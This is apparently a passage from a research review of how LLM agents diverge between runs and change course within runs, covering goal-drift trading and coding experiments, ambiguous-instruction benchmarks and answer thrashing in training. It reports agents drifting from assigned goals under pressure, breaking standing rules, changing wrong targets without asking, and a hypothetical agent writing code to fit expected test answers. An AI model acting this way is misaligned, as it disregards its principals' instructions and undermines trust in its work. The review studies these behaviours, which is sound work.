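A record of each run's actions can show when runs diverge, which success rates can't. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, recorded every action in 8,000 runs. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using separate tools to search for documents, read them and submit an answer. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from more than one passage. On average, ten runs of a question produced 2.3 different sequences of actions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

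Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Mehta concludes that the first search largely determines the rest of the run. That would fit early commitment, which the simplest Bayesian theory also predicts, but noise could produce the 50.5% figure too. A question counts as diverging once one of its ten runs differs from the others, so an agent with a 3.5% chance of a stray action at each step would diverge by the second step on about half of the questions. Some runs may also have differed only in method, for example by searching for the same two facts in the opposite order.

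Lowering the temperature to zero made the runs more alike but changed no model's accuracy by more than two percentage points. In five runs on each of 20 questions, the average number of distinct sequences per question fell from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude and from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini. GPT-5 and Llama still varied between runs, with averages falling from 1.6 to 1.4 and from 3.3 to 2.3, respectively.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined which tools agents chose separately from the inputs they gave those tools. Six models performed 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation had to come from the model.

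The study compares two runs by counting the tool names that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. Their similarity is 1 minus this count divided by the length of the longer sequence. If an agent searches the inbox, looks up a contact and creates an event in one run, but skips the contact lookup in another, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average over all tasks and models was 0.87. The tool arguments, such as search terms, dates and message texts, overlapped less, at 0.69 on average.

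Runs that used different tools failed more often, but differences in arguments did not predict failure. Yagubyan therefore describes variation in arguments as benign. That may be true of alternative spellings of a name, but not of the failing-tests task, where the agent can use the same editing tool under either reading and the argument determines whether it changes the program or the test.

Ambiguous requests made agents less consistent. For tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", tool-sequence similarity was 0.79 and argument overlap was 0.52, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 for well-specified tasks. Competing readings could explain this difference, but vague requests also allow more ways to carry out a single reading. Only four tasks were ambiguous, and the scoring accepted several strategies for them without recording which interpretation each run followed.

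Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps. But the runs were so short, averaging three tool calls for tasks rated hard and about two for easy ones, that most divergences had to occur early. Mehta's question-answering runs averaged between four and five and a half steps. Neither study can show whether an agent would abandon its initial approach during a run of hundreds of steps.

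### The same mistake in every run

Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer. In the HotpotQA study, 5.5% to 10% of questions for each model produced at most two different action sequences and a wrong majority answer. These questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points, far less than if most errors were independent across runs.

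Consistency still predicted accuracy overall. Models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when ten runs produced at most two different action sequences, and 41% to 65% when the runs produced at least four. Much of this association comes from difficulty, since hard questions cause both errors and varied searches. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the association weakened for GPT-5 and Llama and disappeared for Claude. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes agreement between runs of one task from similar behaviour across tasks, and reports that the latter does not track accuracy.

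In *Confident and Wrong*, a companion study of coding agents, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source programs. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, but only 44% of its patches passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, it submitted five patches and all five failed. Llama 4 did the same on 33 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4.

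If each GPT-5 run had an independent 44% chance of success, all five runs would fail on about 3 of the 50 tasks. All five actually failed on 19, so noise that affects every task equally can't explain the result. This doesn't establish that the model misread those tasks, because some may be too hard for it.

Mehta compared the failed patches with one another to check for a shared misreading. GPT-5's patches for the same task scored 0.85 on average for similarity in meaning, compared with 0.53 for patches from different tasks. Mehta concludes that the agent arrives at the same wrong fix each time. But this is a weak test, because even two different fixes for one fault usually change the same file and use the same names. GPT-5's failed patches scored only 0.27 for direct textual overlap. A stronger test would compare each failed patch with both successful patches and other failed patches for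 the same task.

Mehta calls tasks "interpretation traps" when the obvious reading of the bug report leads away from the correct fix. On eight tasks, every model failed in every run. But misdiagnosing a bug is different from misinterpreting what the user wants. An agent that misdiagnoses a bug and tries to fix it still interprets the task as a request for a repair.

Asking the agent to state its understanding of the bug before editing barely changed its success rate, which went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%. An agent that makes the same wrong assumption every time would probably write that assumption down and continue working from it.

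Habit may contribute as well. When Mehta repaired the code in advance but left the original bug report in the instruction, the models still edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. These edits would fit task insensitivity if the agents produced patches out of habit, but they could also have occurred because the agents treated the bug report as accurate.

Repeated mistakes, whatever their cause, are not evidence that two readings are in close competition. If perception is a guide, an agent should alternate most when both readings have similar support. Switching is therefore more likely to appear in tasks where runs give different results than in tasks where all five runs make the same mistake.

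### Instructions that leave the choice open

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that creates ambiguity by removing information from clear instructions. It covers 69 kinds of software maintenance, such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service. The researchers varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could cause. This produced 2,208 prompts without changing the files, tools or correct action.

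When the instruction named a unique target, agents acted in 70.9% of runs. When it used a phrase such as "the old one" that could refer to several objects, they still acted in 59.5%. Among the runs in which they acted, the share that changed the wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%, and the share that did exactly what the user intended fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. Agents often chose a plausible object from the surrounding files instead of asking which one the user meant.

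Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification in 38% to 45% of runs, depending on the program that operated it, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. A higher potential for damage hardly changed how often agents acted.

These results show that agents often settle an ambiguity without mentioning it, but they don't show whether agents settle it the same way each time. An agent that always chooses the newest candidate could have the same error rate as one that chooses at random. Ji and colleagues compared different wordings. The missing experiment would repeat one ambiguous wording many times and record which object the agent chooses in each run.

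Inguglia (2026), in *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, describes two agents that silently interpreted one instruction differently. Claude Code and Codex each added 100 simulated signals to simulated detector noise and searched for them. The instruction was to add signals with "SNR in [7,50]", where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. The search counted a signal as detected only if its SNR exceeded 8.

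Codex took the stated range literally and detected 99 of the 100 signals, missing one that it measured at 7.97. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8, apparently treating the detection threshold as an implied minimum, and detected all 100. Neither agent mentioned the conflict between the range and the threshold or asked about it. By raising the limit, Claude Code removed the most informative cases, which show how the search behaves near its threshold.

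The two agents interpreted the task differently but scored 99% and 100%, and a benchmark that required 80% would count both runs as successes. Similar scores can therefore hide different interpretations. However, this case doesn't show that a single agent changes its interpretation between runs, because the two agents used different models and each performed this version of the task only once.

### Bias and variance

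Hägele and colleagues made the broadest attempt to separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones. Their experiments covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and most used at least 30 samples per question.

For programming, they recorded whether each run passed each of the project's tests. Let $x$ be 1 if a run passes a test and 0 if it fails, and let $p$ be the probability of passing. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

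$$E[(1-x)^2]=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

If a run has a chance $p=0.6$ of passing a test, the error is 0.40, of which 0.16 is squared bias and 0.24 is variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance, here 0.24/0.40, or 60%. For a single test, it always equals $p$. Over many tests, it is total variance divided by total error.

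Multiple-choice answers require a different formula because each sample gives a probability for every option. Let $f$ be the probabilities from one sample and $y$ the correct answer, which assigns probability 1 to one option. The split is

$$E[\text{cross-entropy}(y,f)]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)+E[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)]$$

Here $\bar f$ is the geometric mean of the samples' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is the error of this average, and the second is the spread of the samples around it.

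Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence on questions where models reasoned for longer or agents took more actions. Harder questions usually require more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for difficulty, they also split each question's samples at the median length. The longer half had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

Run length itself may not cause error-incoherence. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced it for every model tested except Sonnet 4. When a run is unusually long for its question, the model may have made a mistake early and spent the extra steps trying to correct it. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variation accumulates along a run unless something corrects it, but they did not test this mechanism.

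Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the measurements were quite noisy. The researchers concluded that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate inconsistent errors.

### Criticism of the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the paper's technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one, and that its experiments do not support its conclusions about future AI. After a comment by David Johnston, RobertM revised parts of the criticism, mostly those about how the paper reports its results.

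The objection about meaning matters for the study of readings because an agent's error-incoherence can be high even when each run is coherent in the ordinary sense. This can happen if the agent chooses either the repair or the pass reading at the start of each run and follows it flawlessly. An agent that acted aimlessly and failed every test in every run would have an error-incoherence of zero, because its failures would never vary.

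In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a reader asked how agents could be growing less coherent when companies are building them to stay coherent for longer periods. Both can happen because error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. If squared bias falls from 0.24 to 0.03 and variance from 0.16 to 0.07, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10 while error-incoherence rises from 40% to 70%. Hägele and colleagues make the same point. It answers the reader's objection, but not RobertM's complaint about the word "incoherence".

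*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results of the main experiment, which groups questions by average reasoning length, fit more than one conclusion. The comparison within each question answers the simplest version of this concern, that longer reasoning is only a sign of a harder question, but it doesn't show whether extra reasoning causes the variation or results from it.

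The criticism most relevant to switching comes from *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, which argues that the single measure combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies. Hägele and colleagues do not settle which mechanisms are involved, and their measure cannot identify them because of how variance is calculated.

### Why variance does not identify a reading

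Let $Y$ be the outcome of a run and $R$ the reading that the agent follows in it. The law of total variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid R)]+\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid R])$$

The first term is the variation among runs with the same reading, and the second is the variation between readings. A study that records only $Y$ measures only their sum.

Suppose one agent chooses the repair reading in 60% of runs and always succeeds, and chooses the pass reading in the other 40% and always fails. A second agent always chooses the repair reading but makes an error that causes it to fail in 40% of runs. Both have a success rate of 60% and a variance of 0.24, but all the variance comes from the choice of reading in the first agent and from noise in the second. No number of runs could distinguish the agents by their outcomes alone, because independent successes and failures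 contain no information beyond their rate.

More detailed outcomes can help distinguish the two agents. Suppose the task has ten tests, and the first agent passes all ten in 60% of runs and none in the rest, while the second agent's slips affect each test independently, so that it passes each with probability 0.6. The two still have the same error-incoherence, because the measure adds up the variance of each test and does not depend on which tests pass together. But the standard deviation of the number of passed tests is 4.9 for the first agent and 1.5 for the second.

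Such clustering would suggest a choice between readings but not prove it, because a single misplaced bracket can also stop a program from running and make every test fail. To attribute a cluster to a reading, the researcher still needs to find actions that fit only that reading.

Comparing actions instead of outcomes brings the evidence closer to the question. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, start two independent runs from the same state $s$ and add up their disagreements:

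$$U(s)=E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,d(a_t,a'_t)\right]$$

The distance $d$ is 0 if the two actions at step $t$ mean the same thing, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later disagreements less weight. Abichandani and colleagues trained a small network to estimate this score at each turn and used it to make agents more consistent. In their best results, the relative variation in task progress between runs fell by 30.9% on one benchmark and 50.5% on another.

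A score from the start of the task has the same weakness as variance. Suppose repair and pass actions always contradict each other, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If an agent chooses an interpretation at random and keeps it, two of its runs have a 50% chance of disagreeing at every step and otherwise never disagree. If another agent chooses again at every step, two of its runs disagree at about half of the steps throughout the task. Both agents have an average score of 5, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

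The score becomes more useful partway through a run, for the same reason that resampling from a saved point does. Once the first agent has chosen an interpretation, its score is 0, while the second agent's is still 5. An agent that changes its interpretation with probability 0.05 after each step would score about 3.2. Abichandani and colleagues' method already estimates the score at every turn, though they did not use it to distinguish these patterns.

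## Evidence from changes of course within one run

Two runs of a task can end differently even if the agent kept to one interpretation in each, so to find out whether agents change course, researchers have to follow what a model does at successive points in a single run. Researchers have done this in several studies, using trading decisions, code edits and answers to questions. None of these studies measured how often a model returns to an earlier interpretation of its task, and some of their designs would have hidden a return.

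### Goal drift in simulated stock trading

Arike and colleagues had agents manage a portfolio at a fictional hedge fund. The instructions set one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step represented a quarter, in which the agent received growth forecasts and could look up emissions and buy or sell stocks. The polluting stocks grew much faster than the clean ones, so a purchase that served one goal worked against the other.

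The researchers then pressured the agents towards the other goal. News articles described more successful competitors, and investors complained by email about the fund's strategy, but no message told the agents to change their goal. Once an agent had started to buy the wrong stocks, it also received articles praising the new direction. Such praise makes a return to the original goal less likely, which is the opposite of adaptation in perception, where whichever interpretation is dominant weakens.

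The drift score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without it. Let $\phi_e$ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its instructions under pressure, and $\phi_b$ the same share in the baseline. Then

$$GD=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure has a score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs for each of four models.

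When the instructions stated that the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 over 30 steps, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was low emissions, all four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to completely ignore the other consideration.

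The score covers all purchases since the start, which makes abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose an agent with the same budget every quarter invests correctly for ten quarters and then buys only the wrong stocks. Measured against a perfect baseline, its score is 0.09 after 11 quarters, 0.33 after 15, 0.50 after 20 and 0.67 after 30. The score rises gradually even though the agent changed course all at once after quarter 10. If it had returned to the correct stocks after quarter 20, the score would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.33 by quarter 30, and an average over 20 runs could easily hide this second change.

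Very high scores are easier to interpret. A score above 0.9 means that less than a tenth of the money went to the assigned goal, equivalent to the spending of fewer than three of the 30 quarters if budgets were similar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o must have stopped pursuing profit almost immediately and rarely returned to it, which looks more like early commitment to the competing goal than gradual drift. A score near 0.5 could come from a change halfway through, from alternation, or from a mixture of runs that drifted completely and runs that did not drift.

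It could also come from an agent compromising between two goals within each quarter rather than switching between them. In one transcript, an agent whose goal was low emissions planned to spend half its budget on renewable-energy companies and half on oil companies, because of "stakeholder concerns". Its oil purchases failed only because those stocks were not on sale.

### When the agent has to change goals

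Arike and colleagues also tested whether agents could change goals when instructed to. The agent had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion in assets, then minimise emissions and sell its polluting stocks. It had to check for itself whether the fund had reached the threshold. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, and the emissions phase lasted 10.

The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents kept pursuing its goal in the second. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, though it kept slightly too many of its old stocks in the hardest conditions. All the models failed to sell more often than they bought the wrong stocks.

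To look for the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token. In most cases this produced far less drift, so the distance between the instructions and the agent's decisions explained little of the effect. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these replies. They conclude that models tend to continue the pattern in their context, but call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

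Nonsense replies express no goal, so an agent that imitates them hasn't adopted a competing interpretation of its task. The result therefore suggests task insensitivity. In the ordinary runs, the earlier replies were consistently aimed at profit, so it would be hard to tell whether the agent was imitating them or treating its own actions as evidence about its task.

The researchers also asked agents to state their goal at the end of each run. Without outside pressure, agents that misstated the goal almost always described a mixture of profit and low emissions. In perception, such mixtures are a sign of weak competition between interpretations. Under pressure, some agents named profit alone, and GPT-4o mini did so most often.

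### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models and a score that can return to zero. If $S_t$ is the money in stocks that match the assigned goal at step $t$, $M_t$ the money in stocks that conflict with it, and $B_t$ the total budget, then

$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\,\frac{S_t-M_t}{B_t}$$

When all the money is invested, this is the share in the wrong stocks. If an agent bought the wrong stocks for five quarters and then replaced them, that share would rise to a peak and then fall.

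No such peak appeared under ordinary pressure. Over 30 steps and ten runs per model, GPT-4o mini drifted, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations. These five models didn't alternate between the goals when an explicit instruction favoured one of them.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from the assigned goal for 30 steps. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. A capable model can therefore return to the assigned goal even after a long record of contrary actions. But because one model left the goal and another restored it, these runs do not show that any model moves back and forth by itself.

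The results that most resemble two attractors come from a test in which the same model acted throughout. The model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the original instructions to call for low emissions, without telling the model, and let the run continue for ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually changed when it used extended reasoning. In one transcript, it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and planned to sell all its polluting stocks.

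Menon and colleagues report that runs in this test almost always followed one goal or the other, with mixtures extremely rare. That resembles the exclusivity of percepts, and the persistence of the old goal resembles hysteresis. However, the agents had instructions to ignore the other goal completely, so they had little reason to mix the two. They also kept the portfolio they had built for profit and received messages urging them to stay with it, and either could explain the persistence without hysteresis.

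Some of the behavior scored as drift may have come from how agents interpreted their instructions. The researchers originally told agents to use all of their quarterly budget but did not specify whether this included money already invested. When they specified that it did, GPT-5 mini went from imperfect to consistent adherence in the takeover experiment, while most other models improved slightly or not at all. Even with the explicit wording, several models bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they already owned. In one goal-switching run, Qwen3-235B correctly identified its current goal and called two of its old holdings "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

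The word "budget" in the original instructions could be read narrowly or broadly, but GPT-5 mini's improvement shows only that its behaviour depended on the wording, not that the model alternated between the two meanings. The score could also exaggerate how long any departure lasted, because the researchers carried the previous value forward in quarters when no stocks were on sale.

In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. They had to put insured patients first, while news reports and patient deaths pressured them to put the sickest first. The drift score was the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the number of possible wrong pairs. It fluctuated more than in the stock trading simulation, although most models still had low scores. New patients arrived at every step and others left, so the score could change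 even if the agent sorted patients the same way. To look for switching, a researcher would have to score each placement as the agent made it.

### Coding agents with competing values

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic tasks and a simpler score. In each run, a coding agent handled 12 requests in random order while following a standing rule that favoured one value over another. One rule required the agent to write passwords directly into the code to make testing easier. The code contained comments supporting the other value, such as a security reviewer's warning against storing passwords there. After each request, a program checked the new code for telltale text and recorded whether the agent had broken the rule.

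The three models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, completed ten runs in each condition. GPT-5 mini changed most clearly when its rule put speed ahead of security and it saw comments in favor of more security checks. By the ninth request, it was breaking the rule in every run. When a language model counted only deliberate violations, the rate also rose, from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth request.

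The requests came in random order, so a sequence of task phases can't explain this rise. Independent alternation is also unlikely. If each run had alternated between speed and security, spending half its time on each, all ten would have favoured security at a given request only about once in a thousand times. The result fits changes in one direction, but we can't tell from the average whether each run changed once and permanently or broke the rule more and more often.

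Grok Code Fast 1 behaved differently on the same pair of values. It broke the rule at every request in one of its ten runs and never broke it in the other nine. This is the expected pattern if an agent commits to one interpretation early in a run, although a single unusual run is weak evidence.

Many of the changes also had an obvious trigger. The comments ranged from friendly suggestions to a compliance notice that banned the practice the rule required, because auditors had found a critical privacy problem that could lead to major fines. A careful engineer who read such a notice might stop following the rule, or at least ask about it. Whether or not these agents responded correctly, they were responding to new information, so their changes don't resemble spontaneous switching between percepts.

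Saebo and colleagues have released the agents' logs, and each run's sequence of 12 yes-or-no results could directly show an agent switching back. But the runs are so short that, at the 5% switching rate in the earlier worked example, only about 10% of them would contain two or more changes.

### A design in which the first lapse ends the run

With far more runs, even rare changes of course should show up. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) collected 84,540 runs of a task based on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children choose between a small treat now and a larger one later. At each of 20 steps, the agent could wait or eat its marshmallow. Eating earned one point and ended the run, while waiting until the end earned two. They tested eight models under 64 combinations of conditions, which varied the agent's assigned age, its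 craving for the marshmallow, whether it saw other agents' choices and whether it had to question itself before acting.

They analysed the results with methods that medical researchers use for survival times. The central quantity is the hazard, the probability that an agent eats at step $t$ if it has not eaten before:

$$h(t)=P(T=t\mid T\ge t)$$

The share of agents still waiting after step 20 is the product of $1-h(t)$ over all 20 steps. Averaged over conditions, 6.2% of agents ate at the first step and 17.6% ate at some point. Among those that waited at the first step, about 12% ate later, or about 0.7% per step. The hazard at the first step was therefore about nine times the later average.

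Early commitment could explain this pattern, if some agents decided at the outset to eat and most of the others decided to wait. But a mixture of impatient and patient agents, each with a constant chance of eating, could also explain it. The impatient agents would tend to eat early, leaving mostly patient ones, so the hazard would fall even if no agent's own chance of eating changed. The conditions did create large differences in impatience. At a given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for an agent told that it was a child as for one told that it was an adult.

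For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the risk of eating rose again late in the run. A mixture of agents with constant hazards can't produce that rise, because its overall hazard can only fall. Eating must therefore have become more likely for some agents as the run went on. The agents saw the current step number, so they might have been reacting to how long they had waited.

Because eating ended the run, the data can't distinguish an agent that made one random slip from one that had permanently switched to eating or one that would have alternated between eating and waiting. A version in which each bite slightly reduced the final reward, without ending the run, could separate these cases. Even then, eating and waiting would be different choices under one set of rules, not two readings of those rules. Only 1.6% of the explanations that agents wrote before eating showed confusion about the rules.

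Bogdanov and colleagues searched those explanations for contradictions, and found statements in favour of both waiting and eating in 0.8% of the early ones and 2.8% of the late ones. These rates cover only agents that were about to eat, so they don't show how often agents that kept waiting had considered eating and decided against it.

### Early assumptions in conversation

New information in a conversation often gives a model good reason to change its answer, so a failure to change is more revealing than a change. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) divided each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one instruction, the model must work out how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs ready if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. A model that hasn't yet been told about the melting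 may answer three hours. Eight snowballs melt every hour, so he gains only 12 an hour and the correct answer is five hours.

Fifteen models completed more than 200,000 simulated conversations on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. On average, they performed 39% worse when the information arrived in pieces than when it arrived all at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so rewording caused little of this loss.

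The drop came mainly from greater variation between conversations. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and measured unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. This difference rose by 112%, while the 90th percentile fell by only 16%. The same model could therefore often solve a task in one conversation and fail badly in another. The researchers attribute the failures partly to models answering too early, based on assumptions about details the user has not yet given, and then relying too much on those answers.

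This is close to early commitment, and an experiment with GPT-4o gives a rough measure of its strength. The model averaged 59.1 out of 100 when the information arrived in pieces, 76.6 when the user then repeated all the pieces in a final message, and 90.9 when a new conversation began with the same pieces. The model had the complete information in a single message in both of the last two cases, so the 14-point gap between them must come mostly from the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers.

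Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 to remove sampling randomness reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it received complete instructions, but hardly helped when the conversation revealed the information in pieces. In those conversations, unreliability was still 29.7 points with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. Laban and colleagues suggest that one different token in an early reply leads to growing differences later.

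The study can't show whether models alternate between assumptions. Each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so the data can't include a model later abandoning one. Laban and colleagues also scored answers and did not label the assumption behind each one.

Newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests with models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The drop shrank most in programming, where some models lost 10% to 20%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model could search for documents.

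Researchers offer different explanations for the drop in performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models perform worse because they misjudge what the user intends, and that unreliability is not the root cause. A method they designed to address this misjudgment substantially reduced the drop. The two explanations are compatible if a model given an incomplete request guesses its meaning differently in different conversations. To check this, a researcher would need to record what each model assumed at every turn and whether it later dropped that assumption.

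### Changes of answer during reasoning

Researchers can follow a model much more closely while it reasons about a single question. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a technique called forced answer completion. They let a model write out its full reasoning, then cut the text off after each sentence. At each cut they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and recorded how the model completed it. For a text of $n$ sentences, this gives a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer without any reasoning.

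The forced answers aren't part of the original reasoning, so they can't influence the rest of it. But in an agent's run, every action stays in the context and can strengthen the interpretation that led to it.

Many changes in these series are brief. A model might favour option C, give B after one sentence and then return to C. Datta and colleagues call this a transient flip if the model returns to its earlier answer within a few sentences. To separate flips from lasting changes, they apply a rule that accepts a new answer only after it has appeared $k$ times in a row:

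$$\tilde A_i=\begin{cases}A_i & \text{if } A_i=A_{i-1}=\dots=A_{i-k+1}\\ \tilde A_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $k=3$, the series C C C B C C D D D D becomes C C C C C C C C D D. The original has three changes and the smoothed version has one, which appears two sentences late because the rule changes the label only at the third D.

Overall, the answer changed in only 32% of queries for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, but the rate depended heavily on the task. The table gives this model's results before and after smoothing.

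| Task | Traces with any change, before / after | Changes per trace, before / after | Brief flips per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% / 33.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 2.02 |
| Numeric answer | 80.6% / 76.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 3.40 |
| Search query | 46.5% / 37.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Choice of tool | 2.3% / 1.2% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.14 |

Across all the models tested, brief flips averaged about three per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions. The models did return to an earlier answer, but most of these flips look more like noise than switching. For both types of question, the researchers recorded whichever option or token had the highest probability. When two answers are almost equally probable, an extra sentence can change their order without changing the model's overall assessment much. The series of probabilities would distinguish these near ties from large reversals.

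The smoothed results are more compatible with genuine switching. Among traces that changed at all, multiple-choice traces averaged nearly two lasting changes and numeric traces slightly more than two, so some traces must have changed more than once. The published averages don't show whether those traces returned to an earlier answer (A to B to A) or moved to a new one (A to B to C). With four options, a second change picked at random would return to the first answer a third of the time, so a higher rate would suggest that two answers were competing. Datta and colleagues already have the data to measure this rate.

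Even a clear excess of returns would be evidence about candidate answers to one question, not about interpretations of it. A model can go back and forth between 12 and 18 while interpreting the question the same way, just as a coding agent can go back and forth between two patches while still trying to repair the program. Some multiple-choice questions might be ambiguous enough for each answer to reflect a different interpretation, but the study did not identify any.

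Choosing a tool comes closest to what an agent does at each step, and that choice almost never changed during reasoning. In 97.7% of traces, Qwen3-4B selected the same tool before reasoning and after every sentence of its reasoning. However, each trace covered only one decision, and an agent could keep choosing the same tool while its interpretation of the task changes. For example, a coding agent might be certain that it should use the file editor but waver over whether to edit the program or the test.

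The models also tended to stop changing their answers well before their reasoning ended. Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 tokens after its last change. On harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, the models changed their answers more often, but 32% to 67% of their reasoning still came after the last change. If agents settle on interpretations of a task in the same way, most changes should occur early in their reasoning. Datta and colleagues did not test longer reasoning or larger models, where the pattern could differ.

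### Answer thrashing

The clearest reported case of repeated alternation comes from the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card for the model (2026), a report on its abilities and safety, describes episodes of "answer thrashing". In one, the model was working on a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 24. Its reasoning reached 24, but it repeatedly wrote 48, noted the conflict and corrected itself.

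This happened because the training process had mistakenly rewarded 48 as the answer to this problem. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's activations and found a feature, a pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning, that promoted the output "48". The model therefore had a trained tendency to answer 48, even though its calculation supported the other answer.

In this case, as in the perception models of alternation, two answers compete and something ends the dominance of each. Writing 48 exposes a contradiction with the calculation, so the model returns to 24. When it next has to state its answer, its trained tendency favours 48 again. If this account is right, the changes should occur mainly when the model checks its work or states a conclusion, whereas changes caused by random fluctuations or slow fatigue would not depend on what the model is doing.

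The episode involved two answers to a problem that the model understood, and it occurred in training, with a faulty reward that most tasks don't have. It still shows that a language model's earlier output doesn't always make it more committed to its current position, because the model can correct an error that is visible in that output. A coding agent might alternate in the same way if its trained habit favoured one reading of the task and its reasoning favoured another. It might write code to fit the expected answers whenever it prepared to submit its work, then remove that code whenever it reviewed what it had written.

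## Experiments that alter the task or the context during a run

An agent that seems to switch between interpretations of its task may have been making little use of the task instruction all along. The record of a run isn't enough to show this, because the instruction and the surrounding context usually lead to the same next action. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

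### Acting without a task

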